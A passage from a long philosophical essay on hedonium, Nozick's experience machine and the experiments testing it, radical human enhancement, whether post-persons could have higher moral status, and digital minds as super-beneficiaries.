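Summing pleasure, as the third premise requires, leaves no reason to keep a mixture of people and hedonium. If a kilogram of matter yields one unit of pleasure as part of a person and a thousand as hedonium, leaving it in a person loses 999 units. Pleasure also counts equally wherever it occurs, so Pearce describes a "shockwave" of self-copying probes that spread hedonium across the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light. He thinks classical utilitarians are committed to this, even if the technology is thousands of years away.

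Nozick rejects hedonism. People reject welfarism if they think that the survival of humanity, or a beautiful landscape that nobody sees, is good in itself. Rawls rejects aggregation because he thinks it ignores the distinction between persons. Kantians reject maximization because they hold that it is wrong to kill people to make something more valuable out of them.

Pearce himself avoids this problem by refusing to give pleasure and suffering equal weight. For a negative utilitarian, the absence of extra pleasure is no great loss, and our duties end once nobody suffers. This creates a different problem, because painless extinction would also end suffering. Pearce replies that only humans or their successors can rescue wild animals from pain. That is a reason to keep humanity going until the rescue is complete, but not afterwards.

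The economist Philip Trammell questions the efficiency premise. According to the abstract of *The potatium shockwave* (Trammell, 2019), improving an experience takes more resources the better it already is. Robots seeking the largest total pleasure might therefore do better to spread mediocre pleasures over many planets than to perfect each one, although over a limited period they would aim higher as expansion brought smaller returns. This future could still lack people, since mediocre pleasures need not belong to anyone with a life. The efficiency premise would face a more serious problem if intense pleasure required memory, attention and a sense of self, because hedonium would then have to contain something like persons. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule this out.

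### Persons, meaning and dignity

People in Pearce's world could still love their friends and work at things worth doing. On Wolf's account, their lives could be as meaningful as ours, provided that people with brains tuned to bliss still cared more about a friend than about rolling a stone. But Pearce also points out that orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object", the philosophers' term for what a mental state is about. If hedonium feels like that, it is not attracted to anything, so even a subjectivist would find no meaning in it.

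Pearce also gives the best argument for not minding this. Nobody complains that an orgasm lasts too long or interrupts their sense of who they are, so there seems to be no reason to want a far greater ecstasy to stop. One answer is that people enjoy such moments as episodes in a life they expect to resume, and enjoying a brief loss of self doesn't commit them to wanting a permanent one.

Everybody in Pearce's world would still be a person, so dignity as status would be safe. The main worry there is consent, since nobody can ask the children who will inherit the new range of moods, though this is equally true of the range children inherit now. Turning living people into hedonium would treat them as raw material, and it is hard to think of a clearer violation of their dignity. According to hedonists, the hedonium itself would have moral status, because its pleasure counts for its own sake.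 It would have no dignity on Kant's view, since it can't reason or act. It would also lack dignity as quality, because its serenity would not be an achievement of character.

The two futures also differ over what philosophers call the separateness of persons. It makes sense to sit through an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, so that one person's gain makes up for another's loss. People who accept Pearce's treatment are like the dental patient. People who become hedonium bear the whole loss, and the bliss that follows belongs to somebody else, or to nobody in particular. (The same reasoning would favour digital minds that use resources more efficiently than humans, even if they led full lives.)

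Pearce suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills the rest of the reachable universe while an island of minds lives on gradients of bliss. A hedonist would sacrifice very little by sparing the Solar System, since it contains only one of the hundred billion or more stars in this galaxy alone. Pearce expects that most objectors wouldn't mind the conversion, just as they wouldn't mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. They may not mind losing one rock, but converting whole galaxies would prevent anyone from ever living in them, and people who hope for a large and varied civilization would mind that very much.

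### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against the hedonism premise is Nozick's experience machine. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) gives three reasons for refusing it. First, people want to do things. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who floats in the machine's tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. Third, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made.

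Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine could give people whatever character they liked, and a result machine could produce any effect on the world that they would have produced. Nozick thought people would still be reluctant to use them because these machines live our lives for us, an objection that anticipates Bostrom's solved world.

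In 1989, Nozick also asked whether parents would wish their child a happy life based on deceptions the child never discovers, in which critics snicker at the child's art and a loving spouse is unfaithful. Few would, and the example involves no strange technology.

### What the experiments found

Nozick assumed that his readers would refuse the machine for the reasons he gave. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered most, more students should have chosen to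 leave for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that the usual refusal reflects status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

Each group had only 24 students, so the 13 per cent were three people. De Brigard also did not test Nozick's original question for comparison. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put that question to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

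Weijers then wrote a version designed to remove such distortions. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society and say what was best for Boris himself. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who chose it in Nozick's version.

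Status quo bias explains less than a third of that difference, on the figures in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Removing irrelevant details moved opinion by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself by 12, and removing the status quo by another 12. It is also unclear whether people judge better when they choose for a stranger. They may just care less about whether his achievements are real, and Nozick's question about parents suggests that people care more about this when they love the person.

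The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have had to give up everyone they knew. Weijers tested this objection on American adults recruited online. Of 140 people offered a machine that simulated improved versions of their friends and family, 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. In a second group of 101, who were told that their real friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, the figure was 68 per cent. Weijers takes the results as evidence against Nozick, since much of the appeal of reality turns out to be the people in it. But a hedonist should not care whether a friend is real or a more enjoyable copy, so people who stay out for the sake of their actual friends value something other than experience.

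Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found a simpler flaw in the Boris case. The machine offers Boris a much more pleasant life, so someone who values both reality and pleasure could think the large gain in pleasure is worth losing reality. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

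The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because it did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But when Rowland asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that people give up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that it matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much.

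Philosophers are more likely than most of these groups to reject the experience machine. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would. This result carries less authority than it might, because Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment and broke its rules about as often.

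Two other studies tested offers closer to these futures than the experience machine is. Hindriks and Douven (2018) offered some people a pill instead of a machine, and 53 per cent accepted it, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, which is roughly Pearce's proposal. The nearest test for hedonium is the machine described in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021). Inglis points out that Nozick's machine and its variants offer a rich life, with chances to pursue truth and beauty, whereas hedonism promises only pleasure. When the machine offered pleasure without those extras, people widely rejected it. Status quo bias may play a part here too, since such an existence is so far from anyone's present life. Still, many people who would accept a good simulated life would apparently refuse pleasure alone.

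### Whether one missing value can spoil a future

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a more general objection to hedonium. He argues that human values have many parts, including friendship, discovery, freedom and humour, and that none is just a means to pleasure. If so, no uniform substance could be best. *Utilitronium*, by Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior, makes the same point by contrast with an AI whose only goal is paperclips, for which the ideal universe would be made entirely of paperclips.

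Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that losing a single part of human values can make a future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind keeps the feelings people enjoy but loses the idea that they should be about something, so it feels as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky was worried about AI systems whose designers leave out one of these values, and an AI told to maximize happiness is an obvious example.

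Values can be complex without being fragile. Suppose that the value of a future depends on three things, *a*, *b* and *c*. If it is their sum, *a* + *b* + *c*, losing one removes only that part. If it is their product, *a* × *b* × *c*, losing one reduces the total to zero. Consciousness seems to work like a multiplier, because most people would see little or no value in a galaxy of brilliant machines that felt nothing. Boredom is a less convincing example. Repeating one splendid day with real friends for ever would be a terrible waste of a universe, but the day would still be worth something. Yudkowsky can reject hedonium without claiming that values are fragile, because it loses so many of the items on his list.

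In his essays on Fun Theory (2008–2009), Yudkowsky asks what should take its place. He complains that most heavens and utopias sound like places where nobody would want to live. He recommends challenges that people meet by their own efforts, new things to understand, minds that grow so that the novelty doesn't run out, and choices that have real consequences. None of this conflicts with gradients of bliss, since a person could climb, study and argue at +90. Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree more about why such a life would be good than about what it would contain.

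Hedonists reply that evolution would have given people the intuition that novelty and reality matter in themselves, whether or not they do. An ancestor who was content merely to feel well fed would have starved, and one who never got bored would have missed better food in the next valley. On this view, the intuition exists because it helped genes to spread, so it is not evidence that novelty or reality does matter in itself. Rawlette (2010) adds that people in the actual world may get more pleasure if they treat things other than pleasure as ends, so hedonism could justify some of the attitudes that seem to refute it.

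This argument weakens the step from "most people care about reality" to "reality is valuable". But evolution also made people enjoy pleasure, so hedonists need a reason to exempt pleasure from the same argument. They usually reply that we know from direct experience that pleasure is good and agony is bad, without relying on intuitions about strange cases. That seems right about agony, but it doesn't show that nothing else is good. Explaining where a belief came from also doesn't show that it is false. Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection gave humans their jumble of desires, but sees no reason to drop them because of that.

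Anyone who is not certain that hedonism is true should also consider whether people could undo the mistake if it is false. People living on gradients of bliss could restore grief if they came to miss it, but if they had been turned into hedonium, nobody would be left to notice that anything was wrong.

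## Enhanced descendants: whether the change is good for us and whether they would matter more

Supporters of human enhancement promise a change that people would survive and be glad of, unlike being turned into hedonium, which no one would survive to enjoy. Bostrom defends that promise in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, but his critics doubt that such a change would be good for the person who goes through it. Even if it would be, people who stay as they are might have reason to fear it, because the enhanced might matter more morally than they do.

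### Bostrom's case for the change

Bostrom imagines a series of enhancements, beginning with changes that are within the human range and that hardly anyone would refuse. Your knee stops hurting, difficult books start to make sense, and you play the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. Much later, you celebrate your 170th birthday, listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and play games with your friends that no unenhanced human could follow.

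On healthspan, Bostrom relies on the judgement of people in a position to know. In one survey, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people answering the first question were tempted to show they had come to terms with death, and he trusts the choices of the old more. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Young people who think ninety years would be plenty may be making the same mistake as able-bodied people who say they would rather die than be paraplegic, since most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

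Bostrom argues similarly about cognition. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. It would be surprising if further improvement lost its value exactly where the human range happens to stop. He admits that people who become very good at something may have cared about it unusually strongly from the start, in which case their eagerness is poor evidence of what improvement would be worth to everyone else.

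Emotion is the hardest of the three because it is less clear what would count as an improvement. Bostrom points out that children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. Adults may likewise be unable to understand the value of feelings that no human brain can produce.

He doesn't claim that this is proof, since even the old and the gifted are not perfectly informed, and people can want things that aren't good for them. But he compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley and hears from a sage about the plains, forests and sea beyond it. The tribe hasn't explored these places, but it would be foolish to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley. Posthumans could likewise live in vastly more ways than humans can, so it would be odd if the human ways included all the best ones. However, the larger space of possible lives presumably also contains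 worse lives than any human has suffered, so the analogy gives the tribe a reason to explore beyond the valley, but not yet to move there.

In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), Bostrom makes the same case in the voice of the reader's possible future self. The future self asks for three transformations, which match the three capacities: defeat ageing and death, expand the mind beyond that of any genius, and raise well-being. He says he can't describe his life, and that the best moment the reader has ever had is no closer to it than the word "sun", written in yellow ink, is to the sun. But he says the reader doesn't need to understand it, because the change can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. Critics have focused on how different the two lives are, while defenders of enhancement usually rely on the change being gradual.

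### Agar and the human range

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises important abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports that Agar's landmarks for what is now possible are Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt and Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Genes that let someone run like a current champion would be a moderate enhancement, while the ability to run a marathon in fifteen minutes would be a radical one.

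Agar thinks people can have too much of a good capacity. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains this with two ways of measuring what an enhancement is worth to the person who has it. On the objective ideal, more is never worse. A second extra 400 years of life may add less value than the first, but it doesn't subtract any. On the anthropocentric ideal, value can rise and then fall, so an extra 100 IQ points might improve your life and an extra 500 might spoil it. Agar bases this on Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between goods that are external and internal to an activity. A chess player may win prize money, an external good, but she can get the particular satisfaction of planning an attack only by playing. A capacity that wins her more prizes could leave her with fewer internal goods.

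Agar imagines a brain chip with the powers of Deep Blue, which stored 700,000 games and could assess 200 million positions a second. Its owner could take on Kasparov but would miss the years in which Kasparov developed his talent. If every player had the chip, Agar thinks, playing would be pointless. The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that players could still show ingenuity unless the chip contained every possible game, and that minds too powerful for today's problems would find harder ones. Bostrom makes a similar point about culture, noting that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs.

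These replies seem right about what posthumans would enjoy, but they miss part of Agar's point. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, reports Agar's view that people should judge radical enhancement by the values they have now, and that they now value feats they can engage with. A spectator who has jogged round a park has some idea of what it takes to run a marathon in a little over two hours, but watching someone run one in fifteen minutes would be more like watching a car.

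The dispute then depends on whether what is good for us is tied to being human. Bostrom rejects the comparison with the clover and the rhododendron because plants have interests only in the loose sense that a clock needs winding, while people also have interests because of what they care about. He observes that a human has a reason to sleep, but that this is no reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need sleep. Appealing to human nature doesn't help either. If human nature is to spread one's genes, it is a poor guide to the good life, and if it is to reason, posthumans could fulfil it better than we do.

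Bostrom does allow that some interests might count against becoming posthuman. Suppose Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and one of the things she wants most is for him not to become posthuman. Then the change might be bad for him, however clever and healthy it made him. Bostrom considers this a special case, but it may be more common than he thinks. If offered the chip, plenty of people would find that they cared about playing chess as a human being and not just about playing it well. Read this way, Agar's argument gives individuals good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't establish a limit on enhancement for everyone.

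### Surviving the change

It may have been better to be Joseph Haydn than to be Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs would gain nothing from a process that replaced his memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, because he would no longer exist. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could be different and lists the conditions that would make survival most likely:

- the change adds or improves capacities without removing old ones;
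- it happens gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He doesn't insist on all of them. Growing up wouldn't meet several of them, since babies don't choose any of the steps and adults don't remember their first few years, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

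Agar worries about people who remember their old lives but have stopped caring about them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition, feel much better for it, and try to convert everyone else. Agar also doubts that ordinary human memory could sustain a single self for more than two hundred years. Walter Glannon had similarly argued that people have a stake in their future only to the extent that their memories and plans connect them to it. Bostrom replies that people can plan projects that take centuries, that enhancement could improve memory too, and that a toddler's plans don't extend to adulthood either.

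Adults are usually glad to have grown up, but the victims in the film are also glad to have been taken over, which weakens the comparison between enhancement and growing up. An enhanced person's later approval is therefore not enough to show that the change was good for her. Bostrom's conditions separate the two cases better. An adult changed by small steps, some of which her younger self wanted, and she can still love her parents and enjoy a swim. The victims changed overnight and lost the ability to love anyone. Enhancement could resemble either case, depending on how people go about it.

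Brennan therefore proposes to reach radical enhancement by repeating moderate enhancement. One generation raises the human range a little, people get used to it, and a later generation raises it again. Nobody's abilities may rise more than moderately above her own baseline, which doctors would measure no earlier than the age of two. Later generations would have to receive some of their enhancements before birth or in infancy, when they have little identity to disrupt. Brennan admits that this will disappoint transhumanists, because people alive now are unlikely to benefit from any radical enhancement. The plan also doesn't address Bostrom's claim that becoming posthuman could be good for us, since only our descendants would become posthuman.

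### Choosing what nobody can imagine

A person offered a radical enhancement today would still have to decide, and the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on "transformative experience" suggests that she could not do so rationally. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something that you could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Paul's best-known example is having a child, which is usually both. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply the idea to enhancement:

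1. A choice is rational only if the person choosing considers enough substantial information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Some enhancements are, or would lead to, transformative experiences.
4. Therefore, in some cases nobody can rationally choose to be enhanced.

They illustrate the first premise with a game show in which one of two closed boxes holds much more money. You know several facts about the boxes, such as that one is orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny, but none that helps you choose. For the second premise, they cite astronauts. Seeing the Earth from space often changes astronauts in ways that earlier astronauts' reports didn't prepare them for. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon with no sense of calling and struggled with alcoholism for years. The enhancements in question include an IQ of 500, merging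 with other minds, and a huge increase in moral concern for strangers.

The conclusion applies only to people who want to pick the option with the highest expected value by their own standards. Someone who wants to discover what an alien state of mind is like could still rationally choose it. Lyreskog and McKeown also oppose a ban, since society lets people have children and fly to the Moon. They recommend support groups and help with decisions instead.

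The argument hardly applies to longer healthspans. A woman of 60 who could have another century of good health already knows what good health is like. Even for stranger enhancements, the argument doesn't support staying human, because if you can't compare a posthuman life with your present one, you can't rationally conclude that your present one is better. A change can also be good for someone who could not have chosen it rationally, as falling in love is for people who had no idea what it would be like.

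Blackford thinks people can only choose by the values they have now, but he points out that those values usually include some openness to change. A student who goes to university expects to come out caring about different things, and that may be partly why she goes. Blackford doesn't think this entirely solves the problem for something as dramatic and unprecedented as radical enhancement, so he too sees some reason to go step by step. Small steps, especially reversible ones, give people information they would otherwise lack. Someone who tried a better memory for a year and then switched it off could compare both lives from experience. Being able to reverse a change is a safeguard only as long as the enhanced person remains willing to do it, which the victims in Agar's film were not.

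### Whether anyone could count for more than a person

In arguing that posthuman lives could be better than ours, Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status. Other philosophers have questioned that assumption.

On the threshold view, a being has full moral status once it has enough of some capacity, such as the ability to reason about what to do, and having more of it makes no difference. On the scalar view, moral status rises with the capacity. The threshold view explains why a professor of logic has no stronger right to life than her slowest student, and it fits the idea of dignity as a status all persons share equally. The scalar view easily explains why a dog counts for more than an oyster, but it may also imply that the professor has a higher moral status than the student.

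Allen Buchanan defended a threshold view of moral status in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). His "moral equality assumption" is that all beings with the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. Persons can give reasons and hold one another to account. In Buchanan's view, a being who did this brilliantly would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. He worried more about conflicts of interest. Gray (2020) explains in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that Buchanan feared the enhanced would find us too limited to cooperate with and shut us out, as bridge players might leave out people who know only Go Fish.

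One reason to think nobody could rank above persons is that persons are already inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for someone else's benefit. Jeff McMahan replied in 2009 that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few innocent people to save a great many. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, gives the example of sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town. If saving a thousand ordinary people were enough to justify killing one ordinary person, but it took saving a million to justify killing some other being, that being would have a higher status than ours. McMahan's proposal gives "higher moral status" a clear meaning, but leaves open whether anything will ever have it.

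Agar accepts that moral status has thresholds but thinks there may be more than one. Buchanan's threshold is strong, meaning that no improvement beyond it raises moral status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't raise it but very large ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds when they sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Intermediate students vary in ability but get the same lessons, and those who improve enough move up. If all human persons are in the same class, they have equal moral status, though there could still be a higher class. Gray supports Agar with an argument from Stan Husi, who finds strong thresholds suspiciously lopsided. Someone just above the threshold who loses a little of the relevant capacity drops to a lower status, but gaining more of it, however much, never raises their status.

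Buchanan challenged believers in a higher moral status to say what would qualify a being for it. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to say. If the qualification is a kind of reasoning, anyone who really understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore qualify. Similarly, he says, you don't really understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem unless you could write out the key steps of the proof.

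That explains why we can't describe a higher moral status, but it gives us no reason to believe in one. Agar argues for one by induction. We know of three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient non-persons such as sheep have some, and persons have more. The capacity for practical reasoning can keep improving without limit, so it would be a strange coincidence if our level were the highest. Agar expects that much cleverer beings would recognize a fourth level, and says we should defer to them if they are sincere, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

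The evidence for this induction is thin. Agar gets three levels, rocks, sheep and persons, only by counting rocks' lack of status as a status. Without rocks, the argument rests on a single step, from sheep to persons. A series of thresholds can also end. Most countries set minimum ages for driving, voting and drinking, but if people lived to 400, we would not expect the law to set another at 300. Similarly, if moral status depends on the ability to answer for one's actions, persons may already have everything that counts. Deferring to post-persons about their status is also less safe than deferring to mathematicians about the value of 0.999…, because mathematicians gain nothing from the answer, while post-persons would be judging their own case. Many aristocrats have sincerely believed that they mattered more than their servants. Still, these objections don't rule out a higher status, and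 Agar's next argument requires only a moderate chance that there is one.

### Whether it would be wrong to create post-persons

Agar thinks post-persons would be bad for us even if they behaved perfectly and treated us exactly as we deserved. Nobody may kill one person to obtain benefits for others, however large, but most people accept painful and lethal experiments on monkeys in the search for treatments for human diseases. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities", as opposed to emergencies. He thinks persons may be exempt from this use because they can reason, in which case the arrival of post-persons would change nothing. Or they may be exempt because nobody ranks above them, in which case everyone else would lose the exemption when the first post-person appeared. Agar favours the second explanation because every gap in status we know of seems to permit this kind of use. If post-persons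 descended from humans, we would be well suited to their medical research.

We could blame whoever created the post-persons for this, but not the post-persons themselves. Agar describes them as "especially morally needy beings", whose needs would come before ours. Nobody has a duty to create such needs, and people can avoid them by not creating post-persons. He doubts that we would get much in return. Rhesus monkeys have contributed a good deal to research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey with the disease ahead of a human patient.

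Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. Agar should therefore consider how animals would fare if humans treated them only in justified ways. Perhaps morality requires humans to compensate animals for harming them, so that they would be no worse off for our existence. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that beings with better moral judgement might agree with Peter Singer that humans rank animals too low, and so might treat us more gently. This is a serious problem for Agar, because he draws his evidence from how humans actually treat laboratory animals but assumes that post-persons would behave ideally.

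Douglas also argues that the harm could be outweighed. In his example, a God-like observer must decide whether to add persons to a world that has all the other present animals. Persons would make life worse for those animals, but many persons would have rich lives, so it isn't obvious that adding them would be wrong. People who became post-persons would also benefit, if they survived the change.

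The example is less comfortable from the animals' point of view. If rabbits could vote on whether humans should exist, a rabbit who voted against would not obviously be making a mistake, even if a world with humans had more impartial value. This suggests that ordinary people have some right to refuse the creation of post-persons. It doesn't show that creating them would be wrong, as Agar claims, because it might also be permissible for the rabbits to vote in favour.

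### Doing without levels

David DeGrazia suggests giving up levels of moral status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) describes his interests model, on which all sentient beings have the same status but some have more or stronger interests. A rescuer should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more at stake, not because humans rank higher. Michael Hauskeller similarly treats moral status as a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. If that is right, we learn nothing from calling someone a post-person until we know what she can suffer or lose that we can't, and an indescribable status like Agar's gives no guidance.

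Gray reaches the opposite conclusion from Agar. He expects radically enhanced people, or post-persons, to control their own mental states, perhaps with implants that use light to switch particular brain cells on and off. They could turn down fear, pain, boredom and humiliation. Gray holds that moral status depends on vulnerability to harm, so post-persons would have a lower status than ours. In his view, if someone needed an organ and either a post-person or an ordinary person could supply it, it would be better to take it from the post-person, who could block the pain and dread. Post-persons should also be last into the lifeboats on a sinking ship, because they would not feel the cold or the terror.

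This argument is convincing about pain but not about death. Gray mentions Jo Cameron, a 71-year-old who feels little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. A doctor with one dose of anaesthetic should give it to another patient instead of Cameron, but nobody would think her life mattered less. A post-person who drowned calmly would still lose the rest of her life, which might have been long and splendid. Gray answers that enhanced people would have experienced more in the same number of years, so they would already have had their share. But that is a point about fairness, and it would apply equally to a human who had travelled widely.

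A rescue case shows how much these views differ. A fire has trapped one post-person in one room and five ordinary persons in another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one. Assume that when everyone has an equal claim, it is better to save more people.

| View of moral status | What the rescuer compares | Whom she should save |
|---|---|---|
| One strong threshold | One person and five others of equal status | The five |
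| Several weak thresholds | One being from a higher level and five from a lower one | The post-person, if the gap is like the one between persons and cats |
| Scalar | The total status in each room | The post-person, if she has more than five times the status of an ordinary person |
| Equal status, unequal interests | What the people in each room would lose by dying | The five, unless the post-person would lose more than all of them together |
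| Vulnerability | How much each of them can suffer | The five, and even one ordinary person alone |

McMahan's idea of inviolability applies more directly to killing than to rescue. It could forbid the rescuer from pushing the post-person into the flames to clear a path to a crowd, even if the crowd were large enough to justify pushing an ordinary person.

The fourth row should worry anyone who hopes that equal status will protect humans. Suppose the post-person could expect another thousand good years and each of the five others thirty. The five would lose 150 years in total, so if what matters is years of good life, the rescuer should save her instead. The same problem arises with super-beneficiaries, who gain far more from resources than humans do. A defender of the strong threshold can say that each life counts equally, however much its owner has to lose. But many people who believe in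 human equality would save a child before a man of 95, so they already give some weight to what each person would lose. They need to explain why that weight should stop growing once the loss exceeds a human lifespan.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks how any being, enhanced or artificial, could deserve priority over us as we have priority over frogs. He finds three possible ways.

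The most straightforward way for a superhuman to matter more than us is to have much more of something that already matters. Depending on the theory, this could be the capacity for pleasure and pain, for rational thought, or for activities such as friendship and creative play. Schwitzgebel notes that this conflicts with equality, because we don't give people with intense joys and miseries more consideration than people with even tempers. So the superhuman would need either to have so much more that the difference became one of kind, as with Agar's weak thresholds, or to outweigh us in practice while remaining our equal in principle. Utilitarians already treat mice in the second way, since they count a mouse's pleasures and pains equally but think that humans have richer ones.

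A being could also have a capacity that we entirely lack and can't conceive of. Sea turtles can feel pleasure and pain but, unlike humans, can't think about ethical norms, and they have no idea that they are missing anything. Perhaps some further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, would raise its owner above us as our grasp of ethics raises us above turtles. Philosophers who think that moral status depends on just one property can reject this, but those who think it depends on several have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all. This argument is better than Agar's induction because it doesn't depend on counting levels. But it would be hard to act on, since we couldn't tell a being that had Z from one that merely claimed to have it.

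The third route depends on how persons are counted and doesn't require any capacity greater than ours. Equality among persons means that each counts once, which works only if we can tell how many there are. Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons, if they ever exist, might overlap, divide, merge or keep backups. His example is a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge, wholly or in part. It might deserve the consideration due to one person, to a hundred, or to some number in between, and there may be no determinate answer. A single vast entity with the activity of several humans, but no clear boundaries between its parts, would raise the same difficulty.

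Suppose the monster split this morning, and all hundred copies are in one room of the burning building while five humans are in the other. If each copy is a person, the rescuer should save the copies. But if they were going to merge again tonight, she might need to carry out only one, and the monster would lose little more than the other ninety-nine copies' memories of the day. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might treat such a being as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. For example, it might be right to give every copy its own pain relief, since each would be in pain. But it would be a mistake to give every copy a vote, because the monster could then win any election by splitting enough times beforehand.

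## Digital minds that benefit more from resources than humans do

A digital mind is one that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a brain or designed from scratch. It could have the same moral status as a human but a stronger claim to energy, land or money, because it could benefit much more from them, even if it never split or merged like Schwitzgebel's monster.

In 1974 Nozick objected to utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of well-being, by imagining a "utility monster" that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians therefore seem to have to give it everything, even their own lives, which Nozick thought unacceptable. Derek Parfit answered that nobody can imagine, even dimly, a life good enough to outweigh everyone else's. But he could imagine an enormous number of good lives, which could add up to a similar total.

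Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers could make such cases real. They find the term "utility monster" potentially offensive and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. A super-patient, by contrast, would have superhuman moral status, like Agar's post-persons. Most of their argument assumes only that digital minds could have at least the moral status of humans.

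### Routes to a super-beneficiary

Copying is the simplest way that digital minds could come to benefit more from resources than humans do. A baby takes nine months to produce and many years to bring up, but anyone with spare hardware could copy an adult digital mind almost at once, so digital minds might outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Owners might also delete each mind to run a better version on the same machine, so many minds would live for a few weeks when they could have lived for centuries. If dying young is a great loss, these minds would have a strong claim to the resources that would keep them running. Copying matters on any theory of well-being, if an exact copy counts as a new person and not as the same person running twice.

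The philosopher David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that large numbers don't make anyone a super-beneficiary. If a billion digital minds each used as many resources as a human and were just as happy, they would be no more efficient than humans, although together they would have more well-being than a million humans. This is correct, but it does little to weaken Shulman and Bostrom's argument. They are interested in the claims of digital minds as a group as well as individually, and a group can put pressure on human shares just by being large.

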